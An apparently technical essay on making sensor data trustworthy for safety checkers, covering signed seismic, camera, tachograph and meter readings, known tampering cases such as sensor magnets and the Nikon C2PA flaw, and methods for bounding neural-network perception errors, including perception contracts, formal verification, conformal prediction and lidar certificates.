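Simmons cites a theorem that an opponent with unlimited computing power can deceive the receiver with a probability of at least 1/√N, where N is the number of possible keys. For DES, the standard cipher of the time, N was 2⁵⁶, so this minimum was about four in a billion. But an opponent who could work out the key from one genuine message would not need to guess and would succeed almost every time, so the security rests on the difficulty of finding the key. Computers can now search all 2⁵⁶ DES keys, so modern systems use longer ones.

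A shared key would also let the Americans forge messages, so the Soviet Union could answer an accusation of testing by saying that the Americans had invented the evidence. Public-key signatures alone do not solve this, because whoever installs the private key may keep a copy. Simmons's solution was to have the host, the monitor and a neutral arbiter each build a signing unit with its own key, and to pass the data through all three. No party could then forge a record alone. The host also could not discredit an incriminating record by publishing its own key, because the other two signatures would still be valid.

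In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons calls this a complete technical solution, on the assumption that the host can cheat only by manipulating the data. But a host could also set off a bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock, and the station would then sign an accurate record of a weak tremor. Signatures are still useful because they force the host to go to that trouble. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* explains that the monitoring network for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires data authentication before it certifies a station.

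### Cases that erase their keys

Signed readings depend on keeping the private key secret from someone who has the device and plenty of time. Simmons wanted the package in the borehole to destroy its key if anyone tampered with it.

Skogmo (1989), in *TRACE*, describes a camera case that works on a similar principle. Four optical fibres, each about 1.5 km long, wind around a fibreglass cylinder, and panes of stressed glass close its ends. An alarm goes off if a working fibre is cut, a pane breaks, the air pressure changes unexpectedly, the temperature goes outside 0 to 70 °C, or there is vapour from solvents that might dissolve the case.

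While inspectors know that the case is intact, they store a secret three-byte number inside it. An alarm erases the number. An attacker might then rebuild the entire case but could not restore the number, because only the inspectors know it. A guess would have about a 1 in 17 million chance of being right.

An attacker might also destroy the processor with a bullet before it could erase anything. The designers therefore put the number in memory that loses its contents unless the processor keeps refreshing it. But the chips they bought kept data for up to 60 seconds without refreshing, and for several minutes at 0 °C, which was long enough for someone to open the case and attach another refreshing circuit. The designers then irradiated the chips with neutrons, which cut the time to 3 seconds at room temperature and 10 seconds at 0 °C.

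Newer Sandia devices erase the signing key itself, after which they cannot sign anything, according to Brotz (2019) in *CoCIM Data Authentication*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has over 1,400 surveillance cameras. It says the active tamper protection in its newer model covers the image sensor as well as the keys. Protecting the sensor matters because an attacker who can connect a false video signal between the sensor and the signing circuit does not need the key.

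Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007), in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, doubt that such protection is fully reliable against a country that owns the site and has studied the hardware. Over 15 years, a team at Los Alamos examined hundreds of seals and found a quick, low-tech way to defeat every one. Johnston and colleagues prefer seals that erase a secret, as TRACE does, but warn that a processor may not have time to erase a long key, such as one of 256 bytes. Elliptic-curve signatures, which Brotz recommends, provide similar security with keys of about 32 bytes.

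They also propose a cipher that protects old readings even if nobody notices the break-in. The device encodes each digit with a different random substitution table and then destroys the table. An intruder who knows the original digit and its code learns only one entry of that table. To change the digit, the intruder has to guess the new digit's code from the nine remaining, so the chance of changing all four digits of a reading successfully is 1 in 6,561. Future readings are harder to protect because the device must still hold their tables. A checker mainly needs protection for the next reading, so this cipher would help an accident investigator more than a checker.

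Sensitive tamper detection also causes false alarms, and an attacker may provoke them. TRACE included a detector for radio interference because someone could try to discredit the system in this way. If an alarm erases the key, a machine that needs signed readings can't pass any command until a technician installs a new one.

### Tampering before the lens

Someone can deceive a camera without touching its case. Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues point out in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* that a signature cannot reveal that someone has placed a still photograph of the scene in front of the lens. TRACE's fibres would stay intact, the pressure would not change, and the camera would sign pictures of an empty room while people moved through it. Someone can likewise deceive a thermometer by placing an ice pack against it.

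A second camera that has the first in view can expose this trick. Baldwin and colleagues also suggest shining light on the scene in an unpredictable pattern and checking whether it appears in the image, which is similar to adding a watermark to a motor command. In a laboratory mock-up, a blue spot they projected onto a toolbox was visible in a brightly lit room. They had not yet automated the search for such spots.

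Like that watermark, the light reveals a recording, but it may not reveal a printed photograph, since paper also reflects a spot of light. To detect a photograph, the check would have to use something that depends on the real scene, such as how the spot shifts with distance when the lamp and camera are apart.

### Pairing a lorry with its motion sensor

EU law limits how long drivers of lorries and buses may work without rest. A tachograph records their driving time, so drivers and companies that want to exceed the limits have a reason to falsify its readings.

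*Cryptographic security mechanisms of the next generation digital tachograph system* (Colak, Bishop and colleagues, 2012), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes how a digital tachograph works. A motion sensor, usually screwed into the gearbox, detects small magnetic changes as a toothed ring turns. It sends electrical pulses through a cable to the vehicle unit, which calculates speed and records driving time. Anyone could imitate plain pulses, so the same cable also carries encrypted messages that let the sensor and the vehicle unit identify each other and exchange protected motion data.

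The tachograph's sensor and vehicle unit use shared secret keys instead of public-key signatures. A workshop sets up these keys by pairing the devices, which requires a master key in two parts, one in the vehicle unit and the other on a smart card that only approved workshops receive. The workshop then seals the sensor so that an inspector can see if someone has tampered with it.

A driver could defeat all this with a magnet. Its field masks the small changes from the toothed ring, so the sensor detects no movement. The encryption still works, but the data shows the lorry standing still. Commercial Motor reported that magistrates in Rochdale, England, fined a driver £200 in October 2009 for putting a strong magnet on the sensor. His tachograph had recorded him at rest while he was driving.

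### A second source of motion

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009) responded to a JRC report on such attacks. It required new motion sensors either to be immune to magnetic fields or to react to them so that the vehicle unit records a fault. It also required the vehicle unit to compare the sensor's readings with motion data from at least one independent source. Both rules applied from October 2012.

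If the gearbox sensor shows zero speed while the other source shows movement continuously for more than a minute, the unit has to record a "vehicle motion conflict". A lorry at 80 km/h covers 1.3 km in that minute, which hardly matters for a record of driving hours. Manufacturers could choose whether to record a conflict when both sources showed movement but disagreed about the speed. This leniency also makes sense for a tachograph, since a driver faking a rest period needs the recorded speed to be zero. The same leniency would be dangerous in a checker that used the speed to calculate a braking distance.

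The regulation did not require owners to replace working tachographs. For vehicles in international traffic, the deadline for replacing the oldest digital units was the end of 2024, according to CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS's *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2023). Tachographs with a weakness that the authorities knew about in 2009 could therefore stay in use for another 15 years.

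Tachographs in new vehicles have used satellite navigation as a second source of motion data since June 2019, and the version introduced in August 2023 can authenticate the satellite data with OSNMA. The owner can still block the satellite antenna, but the 2023 version also has an independent motion sensor inside the unit (Logistics UK, *Smart Tachograph 2*).

*Service Information Letter 24_012*, from the tachograph manufacturer Stoneridge, adds that the new units flag abnormal acceleration in the gearbox signal. If a driver at 80 km/h switches off a device that has been hiding the movement, the recorded speed may jump from 0 to 80 km/h within a second, an acceleration of 22 m/s² that no lorry can reach.

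Roadside officers can read a tachograph's warnings by radio while the lorry drives past. The warnings include motion conflicts, sensor faults, power supply interruptions and attempted security breaches from the last ten days. CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS stress that these warnings only help officers choose which vehicles to stop. An officer still has to inspect the lorry, because an honest driver may also have a broken sensor. Since July 2026, the tachograph rules have also covered vans above 2.5 tonnes in international goods transport.

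The JRC's *Common Criteria Protection Profile Digital Tachograph* (2017) also sets out security requirements that manufacturers must meet for the gearbox sensor. The tachograph makes cheating riskier by leaving evidence, but it never prevents a lorry from moving. Its effect depends on how many vehicles officers stop and how the courts handle the resulting cases.

### Electricity meters that misread without an attacker

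An electricity meter is also on the premises of someone who would gain from a false reading. The customer can run a wire around the meter so that some of the current bypasses it. In some designs, a strong magnet can saturate the iron core of the current sensor and make the meter read low. A seal and a switch under the cover reveal that someone has opened the case, but neither attack necessarily requires opening it. A bypassed meter may accurately measure the current that passes through it and send the result in an authenticated message, but that reading still understates the customer's consumption.

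The electricity company can look for theft by comparing the meter readings with a measurement further up the line. If a street receives 1,000 kWh and its household meters add up to 850 kWh, the missing 150 kWh was lost in the cables, stolen or not recorded by faulty meters, but the comparison does not show which house is involved.

Meters can also misread badly without tampering. In 2017 the University of Twente reported that some electronic meters gave readings up to 582% higher than the true consumption. Frank Leferink, a professor there, estimated that at least 750,000 Dutch households had meter models that could be inaccurate, though this doesn't mean that all of them received wrong bills.

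Electrical interference from ordinary appliances caused the errors. A meter calculates energy by multiplying voltage by current at each moment and adding up the results. An old light bulb draws a smooth current that rises and falls with the voltage, but a dimmed LED lamp may draw its current in short, steep pulses. If the meter's electronics register a pulse as higher than it is, the energy reading will be too high as well. The approval tests had not included such pulses, so a meter could meet the legal standard and still give wrong readings in a home.

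Later laboratory tests found more extreme errors, of up to 2,675%, according to ten Have, Azpúrua and colleagues (2022) in *Estimation of Static Energy Meter Interference in Waveforms Obtained in On-Site Scenarios*. They call the extent of the problem unknown because researchers had little information about the currents in real homes. In *Electromagnetic Interference from a Water Pump*, ten Have, Hartman and colleagues also produced large errors with a shop-bought pump on a normal mains supply. The University of Twente's *Electromagnetic Interference on Static Electricity Meters* describes a house with no solar panels or other generator where the meter registered power generation after someone installed a remote-controlled switch behind the television.

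In a state premise, this means the error bound is wrong. If a meter is accurate to within 2% for smooth currents, a certificate may use that figure only when the current is smooth. A signature identifies the meter and could also identify its approval certificate, but someone still has to establish that the approval test conditions apply. A second meter of the same model could share the error. The researchers found the error by comparing the meters with a reference instrument.

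### The broken Canon and Nikon schemes

Canon and Nikon sold systems that signed photographs so that police, for example, could check that nobody had altered them. In 2010 Dmitry Sklyarov of the Russian software company ElcomSoft showed that he could extract the secret keys from Canon cameras and use them to give any image a code that Canon's software accepted as genuine. ElcomSoft broke Nikon's system in 2011, also by extracting a signing key.

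Most manufacturers now use C2PA, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A C2PA camera calculates a hash of the image, a short value that changes if the image does. It uses a private key to sign the hash together with details such as the time and the camera model. A certificate from the manufacturer or another authority confirms that the key belongs to a genuine camera. Editing programs can add their own signed records, so a newspaper can see how the picture was edited after it was taken.

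Certificates improve on the older schemes because their issuer can revoke them. If each camera has its own key, a thief who extracts one key can imitate only that camera, and only until its certificate is revoked. With trusted timestamps, verifiers can still accept images signed before the theft. Otherwise they would have to reject every image signed with that key, because the thief could backdate new forgeries.

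### Nikon's certificates in 2025

In August 2025 Nikon introduced C2PA signatures for its Z6III camera. Within about a week, a photographer who uses the name Horshack found a flaw, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported. The camera could combine several raw files into one picture. Horshack gave it a file from another Z6III that did not have C2PA, and the camera signed the result as its own photograph.

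The first test image was only a photo of a screenshot. Horshack then wrote a program that converts any digital image into Nikon's raw format, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, and used it to make the camera sign an exact copy of an AI-generated picture. The attack did not require the private key. It exploited a weakness that Skogmo had warned about in 1989, which is that a false signal inserted before the authenticator will be authenticated.

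Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon had suspended the service and announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explained that a camera lost its certificate only when its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, so an owner who stayed offline could continue to sign images. Online verification tools also accepted the signatures because they did not check for revocation, although the C2PA software included code for doing so. According to heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, a final solution was expected to need new camera firmware.

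In May 2026 Canon began introducing a C2PA system for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Canon, 2026). The system supports the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II cameras and includes certificates, trusted timestamps and tools for checking an image's history.

### Photographs of screens

Even a camera with a perfect signing system would sign a photograph of a fake image on a screen. The signature would be valid, because the camera did take the picture at the stated time and nobody altered it afterwards. A newspaper may be able to detect the screen from reflections or the pattern of pixels, but a good screen and careful lighting make that harder.

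Some cameras can also record depth, and Sony uses depth data to help distinguish a real scene from a picture of one. A camera can estimate depth by comparing the views from opposite sides of its lens. If the two viewpoints are 2 cm apart, the direction to an object Z metres away differs by about 0.02/Z radians. This difference is about 0.02 radians for every part of a screen 1 m away, but it would vary across a real street scene, for example from 0.004 for a person at 5 m to 0.0007 for a lorry at 30 m.

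A depth check that finds a flat scene does not prove fraud, because people also photograph posters and distant mountains. If the camera can distinguish differences of 0.0001 radians, everything beyond 200 m appears equally far away. A forger can exploit this by placing a large lens in front of the screen, so that its light arrives as if from far away. A picture of a mountain would then pass, while a nearby crowd would require several screens or a physical model. How much harder depth checks make forgery therefore depends on the scene.

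### Who holds the device

The table compares the systems by what their designers protected and what went wrong.

| Device | Who holds it | What the design protects | How it can fail or has failed | What raises the cost of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic station | The country under suspicion | Sensor, keys and data | A muffled explosion | Separate signing keys for each party |
| Surveillance camera at a nuclear site | The country under inspection | Image sensor, keys and data | A photograph before the lens | A second camera and unpredictable light |
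| Tachograph | The driver or haulier | Gearbox sensor and its messages | A magnet on the sensor | Independent motion sources and roadside checks |
| Electricity meter | The customer | Meter case and messages | A bypass wire, a magnet or a pulsed current | Measurements elsewhere on the grid |
| News camera | The photographer | Signing key and image file | Extracted keys, a false raw file or a photographed screen | Individual certificates, revocation and depth data |

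Extracting a key was the most damaging attack on the old camera schemes because it allowed unlimited forgeries on an ordinary computer. Physical deception is harder to repeat on a large scale and more likely to leave evidence. For example, each lorry whose driver wants to cheat needs its own magnet, and an officer may find it there. Protecting keys is therefore useful even though it doesn't prevent physical deception.

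The most useful evidence against physical deception came from a separate measurement that the trick did not affect. Such measurements are easier to get on machines that already carry several kinds of sensor. A car can compare its wheel speed with its motion sensors and radar at little extra cost, while a news photographer usually has only one camera at the scene.

People who use these systems also have more time than a checker does. A roadside officer can act on a motion conflict recorded last week, and a newspaper can withdraw a photograph it has published.

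## Bounding the errors of learned perception

A camera that signs its images still supplies only pixels, which a perception system must convert into the distance that a braking certificate needs. If that system is a neural network, its maker cannot simply state an error bound for the worst-case checks, as the maker of a radar can.

### Why nobody can write the specification

A braking controller can be specified in one line: the gap must stay longer than the braking distance. Specifying a pedestrian detector the same way would require a formula that separates the pixel arrays that show a pedestrian from those that don't. There are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible greyscale images of even 32 × 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels, and pedestrians vary in size, posture and lighting. Nobody has such a formula, so engineers train networks on labelled examples instead.

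Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, point out that a requirement for the whole vehicle, such as "the car stays in its lane", is much easier to state than a definition of a lane by pixel brightness. They write the network's estimate as h(s(x, e)), where x is the true state, e the environment, s the camera and h the network. The environment includes lighting, road surface and much else that affects the image in unknown ways, so they consider it pointless to prove anything about s.

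### Perception contracts

A perception contract avoids describing images. It assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable network outputs. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give two conditions:

- Conformance: in every environment under consideration, the network's output for state x lies in M(x).
- Correctness: if the controller receives any output in M(x), the machine stays within a chosen set of safe states.

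Engineers can prove correctness with ordinary tools because it involves only the controller and the laws of motion, but they mostly have to rely on tests for conformance.

The network has to be accurate only where an error could cause a crash. If the car needs a gap of 27 m to keep its speed, and the checker allows this when the reported gap is more than 29 m, the contract must require a report of at most 29 m whenever the true gap is 27 m or less. At a true gap of 60 m, any report is acceptable, because the car would not hit the obstacle whether it braked or kept its speed for another 0.1 s.

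Hsieh and colleagues construct such contracts from data and safety requirements. They divide the possible states into small regions and use sample images to find the network's typical output in each. An optimiser then calculates how far an output can stray from this value before the controller does something unsafe. They verify the resulting system with CBMC, a tool that checks program code.

Hsieh and colleagues tried this on a simulated electric car that keeps its lane with a network called LaneNet. In some regions, more than 90% of the network's outputs satisfied the contract, but the proof doesn't cover the rest. Few outputs satisfied it near the centre of the lane, because the proof required the car's tracking error never to grow, which leaves no tolerance when the error is already almost zero. This matters little, since a centred car is in no danger. They also warn against reading the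 percentage as a probability of safety, because they sampled positions and environments evenly rather than in proportion to how often a real car would meet them.

Miao and colleagues reverse a contract while the vehicle is driving to find all the states from which the network could have produced its present output. If the contract allows an error of 2 m, a reported gap of 31 m could come from any true gap between 29 and 33 m. The controller acts on the riskiest state in this state set.

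Miao and colleagues collected 45 scenarios from simulated cruise control in different weather in which the original system violated its safety requirement. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them (73%) and lengthened the corrected drives by only 2.8% on average. It may have failed in the other 12 because they learned the reversed contract from data, and the learned sets did not always contain the true state.

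### The taxiing aircraft

Several studies have used the same test problem, an aircraft that steers by camera along a taxiway or runway. A network such as Boeing's TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. To prove anything about the aircraft's path, researchers have to assume something about how the camera and network will behave at each position.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a generative network that produces an image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two extra numbers that account for variation between images taken in the same state. Verification tools can analyse this network and the controller together as one function from the aircraft's state to its steering. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network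 Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) lists the simplifications this required. Katz and colleagues shrank colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 × 16, which reduced 216,000 values to 128, and replaced the generator with a smaller network that imitates it. Their proof covers only the images that this smaller network can generate.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) runs the network on a representative set of images and builds confusion matrices, tables that count how often the network gives each answer for each true value. These tables supply the probabilities in a model of the moving aircraft, so the analysis of that model does not use images. The paper also adds run-time guards based on analyses of the network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023)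 allows the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and derives the assumptions that the network must satisfy to keep the aircraft safe. These assumptions are close to a perception contract.

The probabilities depend heavily on the choice of images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions. Suppose a network errs on 0.1% of bright images and 10% of dark ones, and 90% of the images are bright. The average error rate is then 1.09%. If the aircraft leaves the runway after five errors in a row, and errors are treated as independent at the average rate, the probability of this in any five consecutive images is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the dark, it is 10⁻⁵, about 65,000 times higher.

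### Proofs about the network itself

A network verifier calculates bounds on the output for a whole set of input images, without sampling. It works layer by layer. If a neuron computes max(0, 2a − b), with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and the next layer takes this range as input. The ranges become wider than necessary from layer to layer, so verifiers often split the set of images into smaller parts and bound the output for each separately.

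The proof holds for every image in the set, but the set rarely matches the images the camera will take in use. It often consists of all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount at each pixel. This includes speckled images that no camera would take and excludes a photograph of the same scene after a cloud has covered the sun. A slight turn of the camera can also change a pixel at the edge of a lane marking from white to black, which is far outside the permitted range. A generative camera model can cover such changes, but only as well as it imitates the real camera.

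Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) show the present scale of these proofs in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. Their simulated car has to stop for a stationary obstacle up to 60 m away, from speeds of up to 30 m/s. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 pixel image, and a second controls the brakes. The researchers divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to decide for each whether the car always stops in time. The table gives the computing time in hours on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor.

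| Camera model | GPU-hours | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Cells undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Most of the failures result from the simulated car's limited braking, not from the network. The car can brake at no more than about 7.9 m/s², which is too little to stop in time from about 32% of the starting states. The greyscale result improves on the earlier method by Cai and colleagues, which left 38% of the cells undecided. For colour, nearly all of the undecided cells were ones the researchers had not yet analysed, and they estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. Engineers can do this work before the car drives, so the computing time is tolerable for one small network, but they would have to repeat the work whenever they retrain the network.

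More accurate networks can be harder to verify. In about 10 GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues verified 120 cells with a simple convolutional network, but only 10 with a larger network that uses attention, a mechanism common in modern AI models. The larger network's average distance error was 0.17 m, less than half the simple network's.

The complete greyscale proof also relies on the less faithful camera model. The greyscale model scored 0.449 for structural similarity and the colour model 0.823, where 1 means identical images. The colour model has inputs that represent physical conditions such as lighting, so its proof at least covers an identifiable range of conditions. But the researchers compared both models only with simulated images and acknowledge that no formal guarantee links either to a real camera.

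### Signs and runway markings

For flat objects of known shape, geometry can replace the learned camera model. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) calculate which pixels a road sign or runway marking covers from any camera position. They train a network on the resulting images to estimate the camera's position and angle, then test it on a fine grid of positions. They cover the positions between grid points using limits on how fast the image and the estimate can change.

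For a sign between 0.35 and 1.5 m away, the largest position error on 1.58 million grid points was 375 mm. An allowance for positions between grid points added 58 mm, giving a certified bound of about 434 mm. This bound is large for such short distances and well above the median error of 57 mm in a separate test. A standard geometric method had a median error of 3.7 mm, but it produced no usable estimate for 16% of the images, and its angle was sometimes wrong by up to 66 degrees. For a scaled-down runway marking up to 4 m away, the certified bound was just over 2 m.

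Santa Cruz and colleagues also tested the method on real images with other objects in view, and the estimates they show stayed within the bounds. The guarantee holds only if the whole sign is visible and noise and other objects change a limited number of pixels. If someone moves the sign, the estimate relative to the sign is still correct, but a vehicle that uses the sign to locate itself on a map will compute the wrong map position. Pedestrians have no fixed shape, so the method does not extend to them.

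### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction derives a bound from measured errors and needs no description of the camera or network. Engineers run the finished network on n calibration images for which they know the true state, and sort the errors by size. If a new error may exceed the bound with a probability of at most δ, the bound is the error at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, use this rule for robots that follow one another by camera.

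With 19 calibration images and δ = 10%, the bound is the 18th smallest error, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that error is 1.6 m, a reported gap of 30 m gives a state set of 28.4 to 31.6 m. A new image brings the number of errors to 20, and its error is equally likely to have any rank among them. It exceeds the bound only if it is one of the two largest, which has a probability of 2 in 20.

Smaller risks require more calibration images. A risk of 0.1% requires at least 999, and the 2 × 10⁻⁷ that aviation allows for a landing approach would require about five million. The bound would then be the largest error on any of those images.

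The rule depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the old and new errors is equally likely. This assumption fails if the engineers calibrated the network in sunshine and the car now drives in fog. It also fails under attack, because the attacker chooses the image. Successive video frames are not exchangeable with separate photographs either, since a network that misses a trailer in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

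Suganda and Hu treat a whole trajectory as one data point and record its largest error. They assume that a new trajectory comes from the same controller, sensors and kind of environment as the calibration data. Even a new safety filter can break this assumption, because it makes the robot drive differently, which changes what the camera records.

### Average coverage and the present command

A bound with 90% overall coverage can be far less reliable for the command the checker is considering. Suppose nine tenths of a car's images are taken by day, and the bound holds for 98% of daytime images but only 18% of night-time ones. Its overall coverage is 90%, but the state premise is false for 82% of night-time images.

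The guaranteed 90% coverage is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. With only 19 calibration images, the bound has about an 8% chance of covering less than 80% of future errors. Larger calibration sets reduce this risk.

A small risk per decision also adds up when decisions are frequent. If a bound covers 99% of readings and the checker makes ten decisions per second, the premise is false about once every ten seconds on average. Many of these errors do no harm, for instance because the obstacle is far away, but a certificate that relies on the bound does not distinguish them from the harmful ones.

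It helps to calibrate separate error bounds for different conditions. Suganda and Hu studied leader-follower robots, whose perception errors grow as the leader approaches the edge of the follower's camera view. They calibrated a different bound for each level of risk and put the bounds into a barrier filter. In simulation, the robots kept their formation more often than with a single bound. Each bound still holds only on average within its group, and a group of rare conditions may have too few examples to calibrate its bound.

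*CoCoNav* (2026), a method for robots that move through crowds, recalibrates its error bounds throughout operation. It checks a normal plan and a contingency plan against these bounds and brakes if neither passes. The method limits how often the robot comes too close to people over a long run. This is useful to an operator with a large fleet, but it doesn't establish that the next movement is safe.

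*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) fits a curve above most of the calibration errors, so the bound varies with the machine's position. The planner then favours routes on which the camera gives better estimates. It violated a safety constraint in 1.6% of 750 simulated runs of a car guided by images, compared with 6.5% for a controller that treated its observations as perfect. The theorem behind the planner rules out violations when its assumptions hold, so at least one assumption must have failed in the runs with violations. The planner also steered a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, around obstacles using the robot's own camera. The paper describes the bound as most reliable near the calibration data and recommends recalibrating it for each new environment.

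### Wider margins for unfamiliar images

A safety filter can also become more cautious when an input looks unlike the training data. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) calculates an uncertainty score for each new input during operation and multiplies it by the largest ratio of true error to score found on calibration data. The product serves as the error bound in a measurement-robust barrier function.

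For example, suppose the largest ratio is 0.5 m per unit of score. A familiar image with a score of 2 gets a margin of 1 m, and a strange one with a score of 10 gets 5 m. If the reported gap is 30 m, the car could keep its speed after the first image, because the gap is certain to be at least 29 m, more than the required 27 m. The car could not keep its speed after the second image, because the gap is only certain to be at least 25 m.

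Yun and Azizan tested two ways to calculate the score. A deep ensemble trains several networks separately on the same task, and the score measures how much their outputs differ. SCOD needs only one network. It stores a summary of how the network responds to its training data and compares each new input with that summary.

In the first experiment, a simulated model car had to pass an obstacle that it detected by lidar. Yun and Azizan trained the car's network on circles with a radius of at most 0.5 m, then tested it on squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. The car drove 1,000 times with each filter.

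| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided | True distance within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | – |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 20.6% |
| ATOM-CBF with an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 70.3% |

With SCOD, the car never collided, but the last column shows that the true distance was outside the margin about four fifths of the time. Some of these errors may have been harmless, for example if the network placed the obstacle too close. But the safety theorem assumes that the margin is always wide enough, so it did not apply to most of the drive, and the lack of collisions does not prove that the car was safe. The ensemble's wider margins contained the true distance more often but left the car stuck in two thirds of the runs.

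The second experiment simulated a four-legged robot with a camera. The robot's network was trained on clear images of a sphere, then tested on a cube in fog-like conditions while the ordinary controller steered the robot towards the cube. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs when it used the ordinary barrier function and in none when it used ATOM-CBF. A filter with a true collision rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a collision.

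The method depends on the score rising whenever the error does, and on the ratio from familiar data also holding for unfamiliar data. Yun and Azizan acknowledge the first condition and call their safety assurances empirical. If no command satisfies the safety condition, their filter may violate it at a high penalty. The experiments used a single stationary obstacle of known size, and they have not yet tried the method on real hardware.

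Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign of deception. If an attacker holds a good photograph of an empty road in front of the camera, the network receives a familiar image, so the score stays low and the margin stays narrow. Some designers therefore try to keep the perception system out of the trusted base.

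## Putting signed sensor data into the certificate

A checker that doesn't trust the perception system still has to determine whether the road is clear. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) propose that the controller give the checker a certificate containing its command, the signed sensor readings that support the command and, where necessary, an interpretation of the readings, such as the position of the lane lines. The controller, which includes the perception system, can be arbitrarily complex because the checker tests its evidence.

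This division of labour helps in snow. Lidar picks up echoes from snowflakes, so a checker that braked for every nearby point would stop the car whenever it snowed. If it ignored up to a tenth of the points, it could miss a motorcycle. A good snow filter would solve this but would make the checker too complex to verify easily. In Certified Control, the controller filters out the snow, and the checker tests only whether the remaining points are sufficient evidence of a clear path. Checking the evidence is much easier than finding it, as in proof-carrying code.

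### The lidar certificate

An echo from 40 m away is evidence that the light met no obstacle over that distance. One such echo reveals little about the rest of the lane, but echoes from enough directions leave no room for a large obstacle. The controller arranges the points in horizontal rows, and the checker applies three tests:

- Distance: every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- Spread: the rows extend across the whole width of the lane and cover the required height.
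- Density: the gaps between neighbouring points in a row, and between neighbouring rows, stay below set limits.

The points lie at different distances, so the checker measures the gaps between the beams where they cross an imaginary wall at the stopping distance. In the braking example, this wall is 27 m ahead, so two points 54 m away and 40 cm apart come from beams that cross it 20 cm apart.

If the largest gap allowed is 20 cm, any obstacle in front of the wall that is wider than that and tall enough to reach a row must block at least one beam. The lidar would then measure a shorter distance, and that point would fail the distance test. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that their code carries out the tests correctly. They used Z3, an automated theorem prover, to check the geometric argument for rows of up to about 100 points.

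A tall, thin pole can still fit between the points in a row, and a horizontal parking barrier can fit between two rows. The checker also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

Chow, Richmond and colleagues, who described the first version of Certified Control in 2020, chose a point density that let the certificate rule out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m, or 90 cm wide at 96 m. They give 96 m as the stopping distance from 70 mph, and at that distance the certificate could rule out a car but not a motorcycle. The certificate averaged about 3 kilobytes, and the checker took tens of milliseconds to examine it. Ruling out narrower obstacles would require more points and more time.

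### Confetti and cables

The researchers tested the lidar certificate on a one-tenth-scale car. They dropped confetti in front of the car to simulate snow, and the controller left the confetti's lidar points out of the certificate. The checker accepted the remaining points when there was enough free space ahead.

In another test, the controller was made to mistake plastic cables for snow, with the cables standing in for fallen branches. The controller left out the points on the cables, and the resulting gaps were too wide, so the checker rejected the certificate. Very heavy snow would also cause a rejection, because too few points would remain.

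The first checker had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the controller and its libraries. Jackson and colleagues reduced the checker to 32 lines, compared with 2,162 for the controller, partly by making the controller sort the points in advance. The small car could not measure its speed accurately, so their checker always assumed the maximum speed in the distance test.

These tests used unsigned lidar points. In separate timing experiments, signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 ms with a secret key shared by the lidar and the checker. It took 18.1 ms with Ed25519, a fast public-key signature scheme, and 506 ms with RSA, an older one. RSA would be too slow for a car that needs a new command every 0.1 s.

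### Lane lines

Chow and colleagues also designed a certificate for lane lines. It contains a camera image, two curves that represent the lines as seen from above, and the matrix that converts this view into the camera's view. The checker first tests whether the curves are parallel and the right distance apart (12 feet on a US motorway). It then projects them onto the image and checks for bright lines or edges in the same places.

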